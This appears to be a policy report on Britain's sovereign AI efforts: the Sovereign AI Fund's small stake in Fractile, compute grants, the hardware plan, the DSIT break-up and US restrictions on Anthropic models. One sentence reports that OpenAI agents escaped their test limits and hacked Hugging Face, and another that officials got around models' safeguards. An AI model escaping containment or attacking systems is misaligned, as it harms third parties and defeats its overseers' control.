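On 11 November 2026 the government announced that the fund had joined a new investment round in Fractile, along with the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) put the round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, said the round raised $720 million. The four lead investors, Thrive Capital, Lightspeed, Redpoint and Founders Fund, are all American. CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, also took part.

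EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reported that the government had not disclosed how much either public body invested in Fractile. If the fund kept to its £10 million ceiling, it owns about 0.2% of the company. The British Business Bank may have put in more, but the whole $720 million round bought only about 10% of a company worth $7 billion, and at least a dozen private investors shared in that 10%.

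Before the deal, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cited a Telegraph report that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". Even £200 million would be 20 times the fund's ceiling and more than a third of the whole round, which is hard to believe when four private firms were leading it. The Telegraph report may have given the round's total as the fund's contribution.

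The government has not disclosed any special rights either, such as a veto over a sale or a requirement to keep engineers in Britain. Investors on ordinary market terms would not usually get these rights with such a small stake. If Alphabet bought Fractile, as Google bought DeepMind, taxpayers would share in the profit but would not have enough votes to stop the sale. Ministers could still try to block it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them review takeovers on security grounds. They have that power without owning any shares, and it probably would not stop Fractile from moving its staff abroad.

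The state also invested late. Fractile was worth about $1 billion when it raised money in May, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026). At that price, £10 million would have bought about 1.3% of the company, nearly seven times as much as in November. The fund was only weeks old in May and may not have had the chance to invest. But its strategy depends on backing companies early, and by November Fractile had no obvious need for £10 million.

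There is also a possible conflict of interest. *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* lists Balderton, Wise's own firm, among the investors. The overlap is a good reason to publish how the fund reached its decision and what it paid, although venture firms often invest together and Wise may have stepped aside.

### How large the support is

One million GPU hours would keep about 114 chips running for a year. The 8,000 chips that OpenAI once considered for the first stage of Stargate UK would use that up in just over five days. If all six companies that received compute at the launch got the maximum, their combined allowance would last those chips about a month. That may be plenty for a specialised biology model, but it is probably far too little to train a general model that could compete with the leading American ones.

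The 67 million hours that start-ups had requested by June would need about 7,600 chips running for a year, almost as many as in that first stage of Stargate UK. So there was demand in Britain for a computer of roughly that size, although applicants had little reason to limit their requests because the hours were free.

The fund is small by the same standard. Alphabet plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). At that rate, it would spend £500 million (about $675 million) in 29 hours. Fractile's November funding round was larger than the fund's original budget.

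The fund is too small to pay for a frontier lab, and its strategy does not require it to. It could still help a young company that private investors have overlooked, or one that needs a supercomputer more than cash. Those cases are the best test of whether public support makes a difference, but it is too early to judge them.

### The money for chips and supercomputers

The government has a separate, larger programme for AI hardware, and its announcements are easy to count twice. In November 2025 it announced a £100 million advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard once made. techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package* explained that this would make the government the first customer for British start-ups' AI hardware. The commitment is unrelated to the £100 million procurement scheme of August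 2026.

In June the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the commitment to £150 million and made it part of a £1.1 billion package. The largest item is a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several types of chip. Of this, £400 million is for specialised chips, including the £150 million commitment and a further £250 million of purchases. The rest of the package is £120 million for hardware innovation, £80 million for skills, £18 million for hardware security and up to £150 million for a new venture fund. The plan also mentions the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but that money appears to be extra, because the other items add up to £1.118 billion without it.

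With the new venture fund, Britain is again using American expertise to build up its own companies. The British Business Bank is providing the £150 million, but Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run the fund from the firm's first office outside the United States.

The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* says the supercomputer should start operating in 2030 and names Fractile and OLIX as firms that could benefit from the £150 million chip commitment. A second £750 million is for a different project, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government planned to award the chip commitment in summer 2026. An order could help a chip start-up more than a small investment would, because it brings in revenue and shows other buyers that the product works. If Fractile or OLIX wins part of the commitment, the state will be its customer as well as its shareholder.

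The autumn Budget on 28 October 2026 added money to the fund, but official sources give different amounts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days earlier, gave £60 million, and Koopman (2026) reported the same figure on the day in *Budget 2026*. In November the Cabinet Office wrote that the Chancellor had announced £140 million. The fund's home page now gives its size as "£600M+", which fits the higher figure better, since adding £60 million to £500 million makes only £560 million. The £140 million may include the £60 million and other money, but the government has not explained the difference.

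The Budget also invested in chip design in Edinburgh, but most of its AI package of more than £700 million went to other areas, largely security. The package includes a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The full £200 million would be more than the Budget's new money for the fund, even by the higher official figure.

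### The end of DSIT and the fund's new home

The fund began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham's new government broke up on 22 July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department.

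That document did not mention the fund, but the Cabinet Office now appears to be responsible for it. It has led the announcements of the fund's investments since the change. The business department joined it in announcing the investments in OLIX and Fractile, but not the one in Agon. Kanishka Narayan is the minister for AI.

Venture capitalists lead the fund's team. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* named Suzanne Ashman as managing partner and Joséphine Kant as head of ventures.

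In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation in 2023, and that the AI minister's responsibilities were now split between two departments. The split could be a particular problem for the fund, because much of what it offers beyond money depends on other parts of government. The Home Office decides visas, the health and defence ministries are partners in the procurement scheme, and the business department leads the competition on efficient computing. The fund has still made deals since the break-up, investing in OLIX, Fractile and Agon.

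## The dispute in 2026: domestic champions and reliance on American firms

By late 2026 Britain was buying small stakes in its own AI companies while relying on American ones for general models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Ministers say the two policies support each other. Critics say the American deals deepen Britain's dependence and put its freedom to regulate at risk. A group of technology executives wants at least £20 billion of support for British AI. Two writers on AI policy would rather build on Britain's existing strength in testing other people's models.

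### Partnership and its critics

Ministers argue that American companies can bring capital, chips and finished models that no British company could supply soon, leaving the government free to spend its smaller budget on start-ups. Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, reported Peter Kyle's claim that the Technology Prosperity Deal had led to £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity. This claim gives the deal too much credit, because the deal contains no money and the United States suspended it within three months.

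The start-ups themselves are better evidence for the ministers' case. Two companies in the fund's portfolio, Isomorphic Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, grew out of DeepMind. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, was a leading researcher there. Neither company would probably exist without a large AI lab in London, and an American company has paid for that lab since 2014.

Kirkwood, making the critics' case, wrote that Starmer's government looked largely to American investment for growth and accepted a series of deals with private firms. Its opponents accused it of weakening regulators to look friendly to business, and of listening too much to big technology companies when making policy. Kirkwood doubts that Britain gains much in return, and asks whether it will give up powers over digital companies for closer ties with Washington. The second Trump administration has said it will investigate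 taxes and regulations that it thinks discriminate against American firms, and retaliate with tariffs.

The suspension of the technology deal supports her view, because cooperation on AI gave the Americans one more thing to withhold in a trade dispute. The best evidence that Britain had traded away its regulatory freedom would be a law weakened or dropped in exchange for a deal. By late October 2026, Britain had kept both the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act despite plenty of pressure.

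Some of the criticism concerns possible conflicts of interest. By September, Matt Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic, an American frontier lab, while remaining chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had argued for a British stake in frontier AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister that his two roles create "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. She did not accuse Clifford of misconduct.

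### The £20 billion letter

The executives published their open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan in late September. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported that they want the £20 billion over five years, through public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment. The money would pay for computing power, data centres, electricity and networks for the government, the armed forces, universities and strategic industries. They also want a fast-track route for urgent purchases of sovereign AI.

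They argue that countries without reliable computing power and models will depend on others' decisions. In *'Resilience or reliance'*, Koopman (2026) listed further demands, including a national capability plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support. The signatories would back British models in fields such as defence, cyber security and science, and would not let critical infrastructure rely on a single AI model.

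At £4 billion a year, the programme would spend the fund's original budget every six or seven weeks. Its spending would still be small compared with that of the American companies. Alphabet plans to invest about as much as the full £20 billion in seven weeks of 2026. The letter therefore makes more sense as a plan to build secure national capacity than to overtake OpenAI.

The signatories also have an interest in the answer. Cosine, the British lab that coordinated the letter, already receives free computing time from the fund. In June it announced plans to train a British frontier model, Lumen Sovereign, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists BT, HSBC and BAE among the partners. BT also signed the letter. Other signatories came from HPE, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo and Sopra Steria, whose parent companies are American,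 Spanish, Italian and French, so the group evidently does not take "sovereign" to mean British-owned.

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, objects more to the lack of an overall plan than to the amount of money. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, said of the Action Plan, the fund and the hardware plan that "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). He warned that Britain could become a "vassal state". UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is a good reason to have more than one supplier, though British cloud companies can have outages too.

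### The case for specialising

Britain could also leave frontier models to the Americans, buy what it needs, and try to lead in something narrower. The fund already leans this way, looking for a few fields where Britain could become indispensable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose one such field, AI assurance, in detail. They do not discuss whether Britain should build a frontier model, but their plan would suit a country that had decided not to.

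Their field is AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and do what their makers claim. It already supports 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms grow around Inspect. The institute would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them.

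This would cost far less than £20 billion, and it builds on something other countries already use. The government has calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the industry would have to grow almost twentyfold, and the estimate assumes the right government interventions. A harder problem is that testers need models to test, and the most important ones are American.

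### American law in a British data centre

A data centre in Britain keeps sensitive data in the country and lets British regulators inspect the building, but if an American company runs it, American law applies as well. Raconteur listed exposure to the US Cloud Act among the questions that Burnham's reorganisation left unresolved. The 2018 law lets American authorities get an order requiring an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting their data and keeping the keys themselves, though an AI model generally needs readable text. An American order for a British public body's files would show how serious the exposure is, but so far the argument has mostly been about what the law permits.

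The evidence that the American government can restrict access to the models themselves is much stronger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreigners from using them, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but switched both models off worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

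The order applied to foreign nationals, so the location of the computer made no difference. It would have applied to a British civil servant using Fable 5 whether the chips were in Bristol or Texas. The critics are right on this point, and it is misleading to call American-run capacity "sovereign" because it is in Britain.

Hosting could give more control if the customer also held a copy of the model and could run it without any connection to its maker. An American order could then block the next version, but the copy would keep working. Some of the companies the fund supports sell roughly this kind of independence. The leading American labs guard their best models closely, though, and none of the three memoranda offers Britain a copy.

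### Losing access

The June order also showed that an American decision can cut Britain off. It is less clear how often this will happen and how much harm it will do.

Even before the government stepped in, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. Britain benefited at first, because the AI Security Institute was able to test the model and publish results that month. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept their access despite the order, but that the European Union's cyber security agency lost its access.

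The American government relaxed the ban two weeks later, first for "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

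In September, Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access.

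The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports, but the practical gap was longer because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The reversal only allows the companies to share their models. The institute still has no legal power to demand them, and Anthropic's memorandum with the government did not help it.

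Supporters of partnership can reply that the June ban began to ease within weeks and that the September request lasted less than three weeks. America also has strong reasons to remain a reliable supplier, since its companies want foreign customers and its government promotes AI exports. A long cut-off from ordinary commercial models is therefore unlikely. Delays are more likely, and they matter most in cyber security, where attackers may be using a new model while British defenders wait for access.

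The executives' proposal to avoid relying on a single model would help if one company failed or raised its prices. It would help less against the American government, whose September request covered both leading labs. A British fallback, or any model that Britain can run itself, would protect against such a request even if it were worse than the best American model. This seems to be the best argument for spending much more than the fund does.

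### Bargaining power

The fund hopes its search for a "sovereign edge" will give Britain something to bargain with. This would have to be an input that is hard to replace and that the British government can withhold.

The Dutch company ASML is the usual example. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Every AI company depends on them, which gives the Netherlands an importance far beyond its size. Even so, the American government persuaded the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China. Having such an essential supplier gave the Americans more reason to put pressure on the Netherlands.

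None of the fund's companies gives Britain anything comparable yet. Fractile has yet to ship a chip, and Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones. Ministers could use export controls to stop a company's sales abroad, but the government has that power without buying any shares.

Britain would have good evidence of bargaining power if the United States softened a restriction because it needed something from Britain. In June, Britain reportedly had no chance of an exemption. The October reversal looks more like such evidence, but The Straits Times linked it to a softer American attitude to international AI safety work in general. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. If Britain had any influence, it more likely came from the AI Security Institute's expertise than from the fund's portfolio.

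### DeepMind and the next champions

The sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014 is the usual example of how Britain can lose a domestic AI champion. DeepMind, based in London, was one of the world's best AI labs, and it came under American ownership before AI became commercially important. In December 2025 the British government had to negotiate with Google for priority access to scientific tools that DeepMind had developed.

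The sale had benefits too. DeepMind kept its headquarters in London, and Demis Hassabis still runs it. Google gave it computing power and spent years funding research with no obvious product, which British investors might well have refused to do. Nobody can know whether an independent DeepMind would have become a British rival to OpenAI or run out of money. The sale did fairly little harm if sovereignty means having skilled people and new companies in the country, but the loss was almost total if it means control. An order like the one in June, applied to Google, could in principle stop DeepMind's British staff from using models they had helped build.

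Ministers can now block some takeovers on security grounds, but a company can gradually move abroad without a takeover by raising most of its money, hiring and eventually listing its shares in America. The fund's small stakes do little to prevent this. The location of the supported companies' owners, senior staff and computers in five or ten years will show whether it has happened. The fund made its first investment only in April 2026, so DeepMind is almost the only evidence so far.

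### Burnham and Starmer

Burnham talks about AI very differently from Starmer. Starmer's government promised to "mainline" AI into the veins of the nation and presented it chiefly as a source of economic growth. Before taking office, Burnham suggested he would enforce regulation more firmly and drop what Kirkwood calls his predecessor's "tech boosterism".

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Commons liaison committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to get a deal, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has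 said that governments cannot leave the guardrails to corporations.

Burnham's actions show more continuity. He broke up DSIT and scrapped Starmer's digital ID scheme, but breaking up DSIT changed how government is organised, and the ID scheme had little to do with frontier AI. The fund has kept investing, with more money from his government's first Budget. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) notes that he promoted Narayan, who had held the AI brief under Starmer, to attend Cabinet. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the reorganisation as a way to bring technology closer to industrial policy.

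Burnham has also been willing to discuss the digital services tax with the Americans, which differs little from Starmer's position. The clearest break with Starmer would be a law requiring AI companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models. Onwurah asked in September whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In mid-November the institute still depended on companies agreeing to tests. Even with such a law, an American company facing conflicting orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, or not sell the model in Britain.

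### A partnership with the European Union

Kyle suggested another option in Brussels on 5 June, a week before the American order against Anthropic. He said Britain and the EU should explore a technology partnership like the one with the United States, according to Martuscelli. He wanted it done quickly and noted that the American deal had taken three months. The United States suspended that deal almost as quickly, so a European deal would need firmer terms to be worth much.

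Like Britain, the EU cannot guarantee access to American models, as the treatment of its cyber security agency in June showed. But together they could share the cost of computers and offer a European lab such as France's Mistral a larger market. They might also bargain better as a bloc, since American companies would find it harder to lose both markets than Britain's alone.

Closer cooperation with Europe would mean some loss of independence from the EU. It would probably bring pressure to follow EU rules on AI, which could annoy the Trump administration and make the American deal harder to revive. Kyle made his proposal as Starmer's business secretary, and Reynolds took over the job in July. Burnham's main international project so far is the G20 agreement, which would include the United States.
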